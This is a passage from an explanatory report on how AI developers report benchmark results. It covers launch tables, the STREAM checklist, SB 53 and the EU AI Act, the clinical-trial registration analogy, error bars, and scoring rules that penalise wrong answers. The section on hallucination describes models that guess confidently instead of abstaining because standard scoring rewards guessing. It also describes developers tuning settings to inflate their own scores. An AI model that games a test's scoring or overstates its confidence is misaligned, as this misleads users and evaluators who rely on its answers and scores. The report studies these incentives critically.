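Some developers did disclose less, however, regardless of which indicators were used to score them. Wan and colleagues found that Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Stanford University (2025) noted that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025.

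The five leading American companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may demand more documentation than the public does, though the index does not test this explanation.

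Developers disclosed more about evaluations than about training data, but usually not enough for an outsider to repeat the evaluations. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a developer can publish the expected card and still leave readers unable to judge contamination.

### What a launch table leaves out

Four companies released models in the first week of September 2026 and reported scores on the coding test DeepSWE. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4 percent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 67.4. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) warns against reading these figures as a ranking, because the companies tested the models under different conditions.

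On coding tests like this, the harness controls how long the model can work, what happens when it runs out of memory for earlier text, and whether it can retry after a failure. Marie cites an earlier experiment in which changing the harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's coding score by 10.7 points. The best and worst of the four DeepSWE scores differed by only 8 points.

Each launch table also mixed new results with old ones. Google and Meta took their rivals' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard, and both said so in separate documents on their methods. OpenAI's table repeated four scores on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0 that had appeared together in Anthropic's. Marie infers that OpenAI copied them, though both companies could have used the same public source. In either case, the four scores were not new.

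Reusing a published score saves money and can be fairer than testing a rival's model with an unfamiliar harness. Marie's objection is that developers may spend weeks finding the best settings for their own new model while representing rivals with older or less favourable results. Scores for the same model can differ greatly between companies' tables:

| Test and model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
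|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 68.3 |
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9 | 50.3 |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6 | 46.7 |

Both companies put Claude Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench, but the lead is 7.3 points in one table and 3.6 in the other. The scoring rule may be one cause, since Artificial Analysis gets very different results on that test depending on whether it gives credit for partly completed workflows. The test version, harness or time limit could also matter. Without these details, readers cannot tell what caused the difference.

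This lack of detail is common. *Evaluation Cards* compared 180 cases in which both a developer and an outsider had reported a result for the same model and benchmark. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6 percent of the basic settings needed to repeat a test, while the developers' contained none. For tests of agents, every record lacked the plan and limits of the run. Some of these details may exist in documents that the project's software did not read, but a buyer comparing scores could easily miss them too.

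A developer could fix much of this alone by publishing the harness, the prompts, the number of attempts and the source of each rival's score. The risk is that readers would learn how much of the developer's score came from favourable settings, but might assume that the score of a rival that disclosed less came entirely from the model.

### STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for the details a card should include, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers only benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents, but most of its criteria would suit other tests.

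| Category | Criteria | What the report should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger in question, which results would rule it in or out, and a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how anyone checked the grading |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, active safeguards, and methods used to get the model's best performance |
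| Performance | 3 | Average or best scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did and how they were recruited, or another useful comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what would have disproved it, forecasts, time allowed for review, and disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so normally at most 23 of the 28 apply to a given test. An assessor decides whether the report satisfies each of these fully, partly or not at all. A report can satisfy all of them and still describe a poor test, because STREAM assesses only the reporting.

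Publishing every detail could help people misuse a model. STREAM therefore lets developers withhold sensitive details if they share those details with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. It also recommends publishing one sample question even when a test is private, because a single question reveals little of the test but helps readers judge its difficulty.

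In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard, which all three had helped write, to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report separately before the group settled disagreements. They also invited the companies to comment.

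Of STREAM's 23 criteria, 16 were satisfied at least partly by one or more of the reports, but no report came close to that number for a single test. The best single-test results were 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports came out before STREAM, so their developers could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues chose them because they were unusually detailed, so the average report was probably worse.

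Every report failed to meet the same seven criteria. None gave a sample question, fully described how the developer had elicited the model's best performance, or specified in advance what result would disprove its conclusion. The lack of sample questions mattered especially for one private test of bioweapons knowledge in the Claude Opus 4 report. The test had only 33 questions, and readers could not tell whether they required simple recall or difficult reasoning.

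The o3 report shows how a small omission can change the meaning of a result. OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which the model picks one right answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every right answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI stated which format it used, but not that the easier format might hide an improvement in a dangerous skill.

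Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made its scores look like modest progress. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is imperfect because the experts took the harder version of the test.

### What the law now requires

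California's SB 53 made part of the practice compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they make a new or substantially changed frontier model available to a third party (Mayer Brown, 2025).

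This rule would have closed two of the gaps from 2025. A developer can no longer release a preview and publish three weeks later. The law also defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it (more than 10^26 operations), so a developer cannot exempt a model just because another of its models is better.

The report must describe the model's intended uses and restrictions. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it must also summarise assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. Developers with revenue below $500 million can publish a less demanding report, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.law, developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details. They must describe and justify what they remove and keep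 the full version for five years.

SB 53 lets developers choose which tests to run and how to format the results. Large developers must publish a safety framework and explain how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", according to the statute as published by Counsel Stack. That gives a standard such as STREAM some influence if the industry accepts it. However, developers must report evaluations only for catastrophic risk, so they can still advertise a DeepSWE score without describing the harness.

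Legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed. For a company with billions in revenue, a fine of that size may matter less than the publicity from breaking the law.

The European Union allows much larger fines. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document the tests. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act scheduled the European Commission's power to impose these fines to begin in August 2026.

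The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories agree to give the EU's AI Office a risk report, including evaluation methods and results, before releasing any of the most capable models in Europe. They have to publish a summary only if the public needs it to assess or reduce the model's risks. Regulators may therefore see much more about a test than customers do. The code asks for rigorous, up-to-date methods but leaves developers to choose the benchmarks.

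Wan and colleagues found that signatories to the code scored slightly higher than other companies on the 2025 transparency index. The difference came mostly from information such as usage policies, so it is not evidence that the code had improved how companies report evaluations. It was also too early to expect the code to have much effect.

New York and Illinois have followed California in passing transparency laws for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California has since set standards for independent AI audits, as CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. An auditor could check whether a model card's contents are accurate, which Mitchell and colleagues said a card alone could not guarantee.

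Enforcing SB 53 will depend on someone checking publication dates. Park (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, on the trade site Forkast, that Grok 4.5 launched on 9 July 2026 without a model card. A card for that model does exist, so either Park missed it or xAI published it later. If xAI published it later, the company would have complied with SB 53 only if the law did not cover the model or the required information had been published elsewhere.

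### Did a fuller card lead others to follow?

Disclosures about the virology test provide some evidence against imitation among developers. OpenAI reported human experts' scores on the test in April 2025, and Anthropic did the same in May. Google's fuller report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, published on 27 June, did not include expert scores, but it did give confidence intervals for the test, which the other two developers had not. Five weeks may have been too short for Google to react to Anthropic's report, but it had more than two months after OpenAI's.

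xAI did move toward its rivals' practice. It had no card when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, but its April 2026 card for Grok 4.20 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as cybersecurity. Public criticism, the Seoul promise and SB 53 all pushed in the same direction, so the example of a rival's card was at most one cause. Nor did more documentation secure a better reputation. xAI fell from fourth to seventh place in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices as a whole.

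In the 2025 transparency index, Anthropic met nearly every indicator that OpenAI met, along with some that OpenAI did not. This overlap could come from imitation or from having similar customers and critics. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Anthropic's by 5. The gap between them should have narrowed if Anthropic's example had been leading OpenAI to disclose more.

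## Journals and conferences: publication conditions that change reporting

Journal editors can refuse to publish work that doesn't meet their reporting conditions, which gives them leverage over researchers and companies that need to publish. Critics of an AI developer lack that leverage, though they can embarrass it into disclosing more. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals jointly made registration a condition of publishing clinical trials, and thousands of trials appeared in a public registry within months of the rule taking effect. Machine learning conferences have also set conditions for publication, with less clear results. The largest AI developers can ignore those conditions because they announce their models on their own websites.

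### The medical editors' joint rule

A company that publishes only its favourable clinical trials misleads doctors, much as a developer misleads buyers by testing 27 variants of a model and publishing the best score. Registering a trial creates a public record of it before anyone knows the result.

Researchers had asked for registries of clinical trials for decades. *Registering transparency* (Fernández-González, 2023) traces the idea of a general registry to a letter that Thomas Chalmers wrote in 1977. In 1986 John Simes compared an analysis of published trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer with an analysis of registered trials, and found that the results differed. The United States opened a registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but registration remained largely voluntary. The issue became a public scandal in June 2004, when New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for withholding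 negative results about its antidepressant Paxil in children.

Three months later the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) ran the same editorial, *Clinical Trial Registration*, in all 11 member journals, including The New England Journal of Medicine, The Lancet and JAMA. The editors said they would consider a new trial for publication only if its investigators had registered it by the time they began enrolling patients. The rule covered trials that started enrolment after 1 July 2005. Investigators with trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register them.

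If one journal had imposed this rule alone, a company with an unregistered trial could have sent its paper to a rival journal of similar standing and been no worse off, while the first journal would have lost the paper. The journals therefore faced something like the prisoner's dilemma from the two-developer game, since each could gain papers by keeping the old rule while its rivals changed. Once they had all signed, a company whose paper The Lancet rejected under the rule would also be rejected by JAMA. The editorial does not make this argument, but the simultaneous announcement and common deadline fit it.

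Breaking the agreement would also have been easy to spot, because any reader could check whether a trial published in a member journal had been registered before enrolment.

The rule affected many papers that those 11 journals never published. Investigators had to register a trial before enrolling participants, often years before they knew the result or chose a journal. Anyone who might want to publish in The Lancet therefore had to register, even if the paper eventually went elsewhere.

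### A rush to register

Companies and researchers feared that registration would be burdensome and stifle competition, according to the editors' own review of the policy, *Clinical trial registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007). They still registered their trials, and the number on ClinicalTrials.gov rose 73 percent, from 13,153 before the policy to 22,714 one month after it took effect. By April 2007 the site held more than 40,000 trials, and scores of other journals had adopted the rule.

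The Paxil scandal and a World Health Organization campaign also encouraged registration, but the timing of the surge suggests that the editors' deadline mattered more. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, a study of a Japanese registry, found 112 registrations in September 2005 and fewer than 40 a month from October until May 2008. Deborah Zarin, who directed ClinicalTrials.gov, also dated the "avalanche" of registrations to the editors' announcement, according to *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies*. Ganguli reports in *A Question of Quality* that universities showed the sharpest surge before the deadline, which makes sense because academic careers depend on publication.

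*Comparative Effectiveness Research* notes that a US law passed in 2007 also made registration compulsory for many trials, so growth in registration after that year is harder to credit to the journals.

### Blank fields, late entries and changed outcomes

In May 2005 some drug companies were registering trials but revealing little about them, entering phrases such as "investigational drug" in the field for the drug's name (*Update on Trials Registration*, De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005). In response, De Angelis, Drazen and their fellow editors adopted a list of 20 required fields and warned that they would treat a record with missing or meaningless entries as inadequate.

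The warning seems to have worked for drug names but not for everything else. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, found that vague entries for the treatment fell from 10 percent to 2 percent of industry records. But for 24 percent of the 2,670 studies they registered in that period, companies left blank the primary outcome, which is the main result a trial is designed to measure. Without it, readers cannot tell whether the investigators later switched to a measure that gave a better result.

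Many trials were also registered long after they had begun. *Calcium Supplementation Increases Blood Creatinine Concentration in a Randomized Controlled Trial* reports a study that the first ethics board approved in August 2003 and the investigators registered on 7 September 2005, six days before the deadline. They explained that they had only then learned they could register it. The editors' rule allowed late registration for ongoing trials, but such a late record is weak evidence of what investigators originally planned.

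Investigators can also change a trial's record after registering it. *Prevalence of primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined the registry as of October 2012. By its counts, investigators had changed the primary outcome in 28,229 of the 89,204 trials it classified by funder, or about 32 percent. The share was 36 percent for industry-funded trials and 29 percent for publicly funded ones.

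Those figures probably overstate deliberate switching. They count changes to the registry entry, which could include filling in a blank field, and they don't show whether the investigators had already seen their results. The share also drops from 62 percent for trials registered in 2007 to 28 percent for those registered in 2008. Such a sudden fall looks more like a change in how the registry worked than in researchers' honesty.

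Registration makes switching easier to detect. ClinicalTrials.gov archives every change to a record and opened that archive to the public in October 2006, according to *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* still treats registration before enrolment as the minimum and tells authors to give the registration date, which exposes late registration.

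Habibzadeh (2011), in *Clinical trial registration*, identified a conflict within the rule. The editors wanted the results of all trials to become public, but they had to reject unregistered trials without review, so those results might stay hidden. This problem is hard to avoid because, if editors regularly made exceptions for interesting results, companies could wait for the results before deciding whether to disclose a trial.

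### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced reporting conditions in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the programme, in which authors had to complete a checklist about their methods, the conference expected them to release their code, and volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers.

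The checklist included questions such as whether a paper described how its authors had run the experiments and whether it had clearly defined error bars. Authors could answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" when they submitted the paper and again with the final version. NeurIPS said it expected code but did not require it, so its code policy was less strict than the medical editors' rule.

The table below shows the percentage of papers with code. ICML is another large machine learning conference.

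| Conference | At submission | Final version | Policy on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Not reported | Below 50 | Authors may include it |
| ICML 2019 | 36 | 67 | Highly encouraged, and considered in decisions |
| NeurIPS 2019 | 40 | 74.4 | Expected, but not required |

The rise from below 50 to 74.4 percent is encouraging, but the programme may not have caused it. Every author faced the new policy in the same year, so there was no comparison group. Code sharing was already becoming more common, and ICML reached 67 percent with a different policy. The rise from 40 to 74.4 percent within 2019 also doesn't show that authors changed their minds, because the first figure covers all 6,743 submissions and the second covers only papers that reached a final version. Reviewers gave higher scores to papers with code, so those papers were probably more likely to reach that stage.

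Authors also fill in the checklist themselves. When they said they had provided code at submission, at least one reviewer confirmed it in only 71.5 percent of cases. Pineau and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers. NeurIPS could have tested this by giving the checklist to a random half of authors. It ran a similar experiment in 2014, when it sent a tenth of submissions to two separate groups of reviewers to see how often they agreed.

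Unlike the medical journals, NeurIPS did not need its rivals to adopt the same rule. Submissions rose by nearly 40 percent that year, so the new conditions did not visibly drive authors away. NeurIPS also required much less of authors, who could complete the checklist after finishing the research and could decline to share code for a good reason.

Industry researchers often left code out of their first submission, but most reported providing it by the final version. This suggests that companies will accept some disclosure when their researchers want to publish. The answers about error bars were less encouraging, because researchers said error bars did not apply to 36 percent of submissions, although theory was listed as the main subject for only 9 percent.

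### Why a two-point lead may be noise

NeurIPS later expanded the item on error bars into a question about statistical significance, which *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) reproduces. Authors can answer "yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least their main experiments. They should state what variation the bars cover, how they calculated them, and whether they show standard deviations or standard errors. The checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) has nearly the same guidance.

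Suppose a model scores 80 percent on a test of 500 questions. The formula from the chemistry example gives a standard error of about 1.8 points. The standard deviation is 40 points, because it describes how much the result varies between questions, each scored 0 or 100. A reader can't interpret an error bar without knowing which of the two it shows.

The standard error of the gap is about 2.5 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval for A's lead runs from roughly −3 to +7 points. If the two models were equally good, a gap of at least two points in either direction would appear more than 40 percent of the time. By this method, a two-point lead would need a test of nearly 3,000 questions to be statistically significant.

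### Miller's corrections

That calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) of Anthropic recommends comparing models question by question when they have taken the same test. Miller notes that models tend to do well or badly on the same questions, so comparing them this way cancels out much of the variation.

The same two-point lead can then mean different things. A answers 10 more of the 500 questions correctly than B in both cases below.

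| Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right | Standard error of the gap | Significant at 95 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 0.9 points | Yes |
| 60 | 50 | 2.1 points | No |

Miller also recommends accounting for related questions when calculating the standard error, which can make a lead less certain. Many tests ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get all the questions about it wrong, so related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Suppose the 500 questions consist of five about each of 100 passages, and a model always gets either all five right or all five wrong. The test then has only 100 independent results, and the standard error at 80 percent is 4 points instead of 1.8.

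Real tests fall between these extremes. Miller measured the effect using Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points when Miller accounted for the grouping of questions by passage.

Evaluators can also reduce noise by asking each question several times and averaging the scores, but the benefit is limited because some of the uncertainty comes from which questions are on the test. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, four answers per question reduce the standard error by about 29 percent, and unlimited repeats reduce it by no more than 42 percent.

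Miller suggests that developers report the number of questions and the standard error beside each score, along with the number of groups when questions are related. A developer can do this alone without changing its headline score. Comparing models question by question is harder because it requires the rival model's results on each question. A launch table that copies a rival's overall score from another company doesn't include those results.

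When Miller wrote, error bars were still rare on question-and-answer tests, although Chatbot Arena had made confidence intervals familiar. Miller named Meta's Llama 3 report as an exception, but its intervals were probably too narrow on reading tests, where it ignored how questions were grouped, and too wide on tests that gave partial credit.

No one seems to have counted how many launch reports in 2026 report uncertainty. Of the three developers' virology results from 2025, only Google's came with confidence intervals.

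A small standard error also does not rule out errors that affect every question. Narrow error bars on LLaMA's conflicting MMLU scores, for example, would not have shown that the grading programs differed.

### Launches do not wait for reviewers

Journal articles matter to a drug company because doctors rely on published trials to judge a treatment. By contrast, an AI developer's customers can try a model the day it comes out and read its scores on the developer's website. A journal that later rejects a paper about the model cannot undo the launch.

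Peer review is also slow compared with model releases. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argued that standard scoring rewards guessing. Nature received the paper on 1 July 2025, accepted it on 15 April 2026 and published it a week later. In those ten months OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, released GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, among other models. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 followed two days after the paper appeared. If a developer held back each model for a similar review, the next model would often be ready before the reviewed one could launch.

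Kalai and colleagues posted a preprint on 4 September 2025, so other developers could read the argument much sooner. Preprints make slow review less of a problem, but they also weaken an editor's bargaining position, since most readers may already have seen the results.

### What reviewers obtained from DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek posted *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on its R1 model, as a preprint on 22 January 2025, and Nature published the peer-reviewed version on 17 September. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review.

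In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek toned down descriptions that made R1 sound human and clarified technical details, including what kinds of data it had used and how safe the model was. DeepSeek also addressed media reports that researchers at OpenAI suspected it of training R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. It told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, though its base model would have taken in AI-generated text already on the web.

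The published version contains other useful disclosures, although it is unclear whether reviewers asked for them. DeepSeek revealed that training R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, also reported results on fresh test sets, which help address contamination. They rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and said that adding a separate risk control system improved safety. Nature published the review file alongside the paper.

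Even after peer review, DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so nobody else could fully check its answer about OpenAI's outputs. The paper also kept a passage about the model's "aha moment", despite the effort to describe the model in less human terms.

The R1 paper's use of statistics is also hard to interpret. The main results table uses bold for statistically significant scores but does not show what each was compared with. R1's score of 79.8 percent on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics contest, is in bold, but the previous development version scored 78.1 percent, a difference of about half a problem. If the 30 problems are treated as a sample from a wider range of mathematics, as in Miller's method, a gap that small is very unlikely to be significant. The significance test may have covered only variation between repeated attempts, or compared R1 with a weaker version.

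Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, called the paper "a very welcome precedent". Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* described such outside scrutiny as rare for an AI company. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* raises the still unsettled question of which criteria reviewers should apply when companies publish large models as scientific achievements.

DeepSeek had little to lose from the eight-month wait for publication because R1 was already available. By the time the paper appeared, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face. Other developers could also launch first and submit a full report afterwards. Reviewers could then correct the report, but customers would already have seen the original scores at launch.

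Editors who wanted to influence launch scores would need a condition that developers must meet before launch, similar to trial registration. For example, several journals and conferences could agree to consider a model report only if the developer had registered its tests, harness and scoring rule before running the final evaluation. A developer with no plans to publish could ignore this rule, but it would be harder to ignore for academic evaluators and benchmark authors, whose tests developers often depend on.

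## Penalties for wrong answers: an attempt to change how every test is scored

Registering a test in advance would show which scoring rule a developer had chosen, but it would not fix the usual rule, which gives zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". Under that rule, a model gains by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. In September 2025 Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, called on the field to change how it scores its main tests. By December 2026 Anthropic and Artificial Analysis were both publishing a score that subtracts points for wrong answers, but Humanity's Last Exam and the leading coding tests still gave no credit for "I don't know".

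### Why a model does better by guessing

A hallucination is a plausible, confident falsehood in a model's output. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. The intended answer was the Production Guild of Great Britain. All three gave a wrong answer instead of "I don't know". ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

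Some of these errors begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. A model can learn spelling from its patterns, but no pattern will tell it a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, the share of such facts that a model gets wrong at this stage will be at least about as large as the share that appear only once in the training text. If 20 percent of the birthdays appear once, the model should invent at least 20 percent of birthdays. This holds even if every statement in the text is true. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the text mentions it many times.

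Developers can reduce these errors in later training, for example by teaching a model to abstain. But they also compare versions of a model by their test scores, and most tests are scored in a way that discourages abstaining. Under the usual rule, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, and guessing scores better on average than abstaining however small that chance is.

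### From a penalty to a confidence threshold

The remedy is to subtract *L* points for a wrong answer and leave an abstention at zero. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, a guess earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. That is more than zero when

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

The right-hand side is the threshold *t*, the confidence a model needs before a guess pays.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed |
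|---|---|
| 0 | Any |
| 1 | 50 percent |
| 3 | 75 percent |
| 9 | 90 percent |

An examiner can get the same effect without negative scores by giving *t* points for an abstention and zero for an error. With a threshold of 75 percent, an abstention earns three quarters of a point. This only rescales the scores, so the ranking of models doesn't change.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions and both know the answers to 60. One abstains on the other 40, while the other guesses and gets 8 right and 32 wrong. The guesser scores 68 to the abstainer's 60 if only accuracy counts, but 36 to 60 if 1 point is deducted for each wrong answer. The two models tie when the penalty is 0.25 points, because the threshold at which guessing neither raises nor lowers the score is then 20 percent, and the guesser was right on exactly 20 percent of its guesses.

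Error penalties are much older than language models. C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between making errors and declining to answer in 1970, for automatic recognition systems. Kalai and colleagues add two proposals, that test authors state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric, and that penalties apply to the tests developers already report. A separate hallucination test has little influence if a developer loses points on every other test by making its model more cautious. Kalai and colleagues cite Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that hallucination tests "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

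### Ten popular tests

To see how common the problem was, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks. Eight came from Stanford's HELM Capabilities and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, two leaderboards that combined existing tests. The others were SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know".

The exception was WildBench, in which an AI judge rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. A reply that admits to not knowing the answer could therefore score below one that contains made-up facts.

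Ten tests are a small sample, and the researchers chose them by hand, but the ten include MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench, which developers had been reporting for their leading models. A stronger objection is that guessing does more harm on some of these tests than on others. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas, so a failed attempt rarely means the model invented a fact. In SWE-bench, a programmer could run the software's tests and discard a fix that failed.

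### GPT-5 mini and o4-mini

SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how much the scoring rule can matter. Graders mark each response as right, wrong or not attempted. Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on it, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5 mini.

| Percentage of questions | GPT-5 mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Wrong | 20.8 | 76.8 |
| Not attempted | 63.2 | 2.6 |
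| Right minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |

OpenAI's newer model scores 4.6 points lower than the older one on accuracy, but more than 50 points higher when one point is deducted for each wrong answer. A model that answered "I don't know" every time would have beaten both under that penalty.

The researchers then told the models that wrong answers carried no penalty and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5 mini's abstentions fell to 1.5 percent and its accuracy rose to 21.8 percent, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2 percent. The earlier difference in accuracy had come from o4-mini guessing more often. GPT-5 mini's earlier abstentions also look well judged, because when it answered almost everything, its right answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by 56.

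Developers often use accuracy as SimpleQA's headline score, though its creators did not intend this. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's launch of Gemini 3 as an example.

### Four models with the penalty stated

A second experiment looked at whether a developer would want to adopt a simple method for reducing errors. A model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't. Kalai and colleagues tried this on all 4,326 questions with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

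Each cell below shows the score without the extra step, then with it. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, a penalty of 1 per wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Net score, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
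| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

A developer might reject the method because, as the first column shows, it lowered accuracy for all four models. The step sometimes discarded a right answer, but it removed many more wrong ones. GPT-5's error rate, which is its accuracy minus its net score, fell from 44 to 14 percent, while its accuracy fell by 7 points.

The second column shows that the extra step would have been worthwhile even if the penalty had not been stated. Stating the penalty also helped by letting a model adjust before it answered. Without the extra step, Grok 4's net score rose from 2 to 22 when the question included the penalty.

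The gains in the third column are weaker evidence for the proposal because they came from a different method from the one that lowered accuracy in the first column. When the question said there was no penalty, abstaining made no sense, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. This raised accuracy by one or two points, but the experiment does not show that a single error-reducing method improves both scores.

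The models were overconfident even with the rule stated. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the extra step, so each would have scored higher by never answering. Kalai and colleagues caution against ranking the models by these results, because they ran each model on default settings and did not equalise costs.

### Anthropic's net score

Anthropic has gone furthest among the leading developers in reporting a score that penalises wrong answers. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it called this net score "a primary metric" for honesty and reported it on three sets of factual questions: a private set of its own, Google's revised version of SimpleQA, and Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience.

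The new score changed how Anthropic interpreted one result. When Anthropic set the model to work harder on each question, the model gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score fell. Judged by accuracy alone, the extra effort would have looked like an improvement.

Anthropic has kept using net score. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of its card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes net score as the key metric on the factual tests. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a net score of 0.57, or 57 points, for Claude Mythos 5.1 on the public AA-Omniscience questions. This was slightly below Mythos 5's score, though within the margin of error, because the new model abstained less and gave more right and wrong answers.

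The September card reports this result in its alignment assessment, well before the capabilities section, which includes Humanity's Last Exam and the coding tests. Anthropic could therefore add net score to the card without dropping any of the numbers that buyers compare with rivals'. It also had reason to expect good results, since Claude models had the three lowest hallucination rates when AA-Omniscience came out.

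It is unclear whether the OpenAI researchers influenced Anthropic. The Opus 4.6 card came out five months after their preprint, but in it Anthropic explains the choice by saying that an honest model should recognise what it doesn't know, an idea the company could easily have reached independently. There is clearer evidence of influence in the other direction, since the Nature version of the paper cites Anthropic's net score and suggests stating its penalty in the prompt.

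### What OpenAI reports

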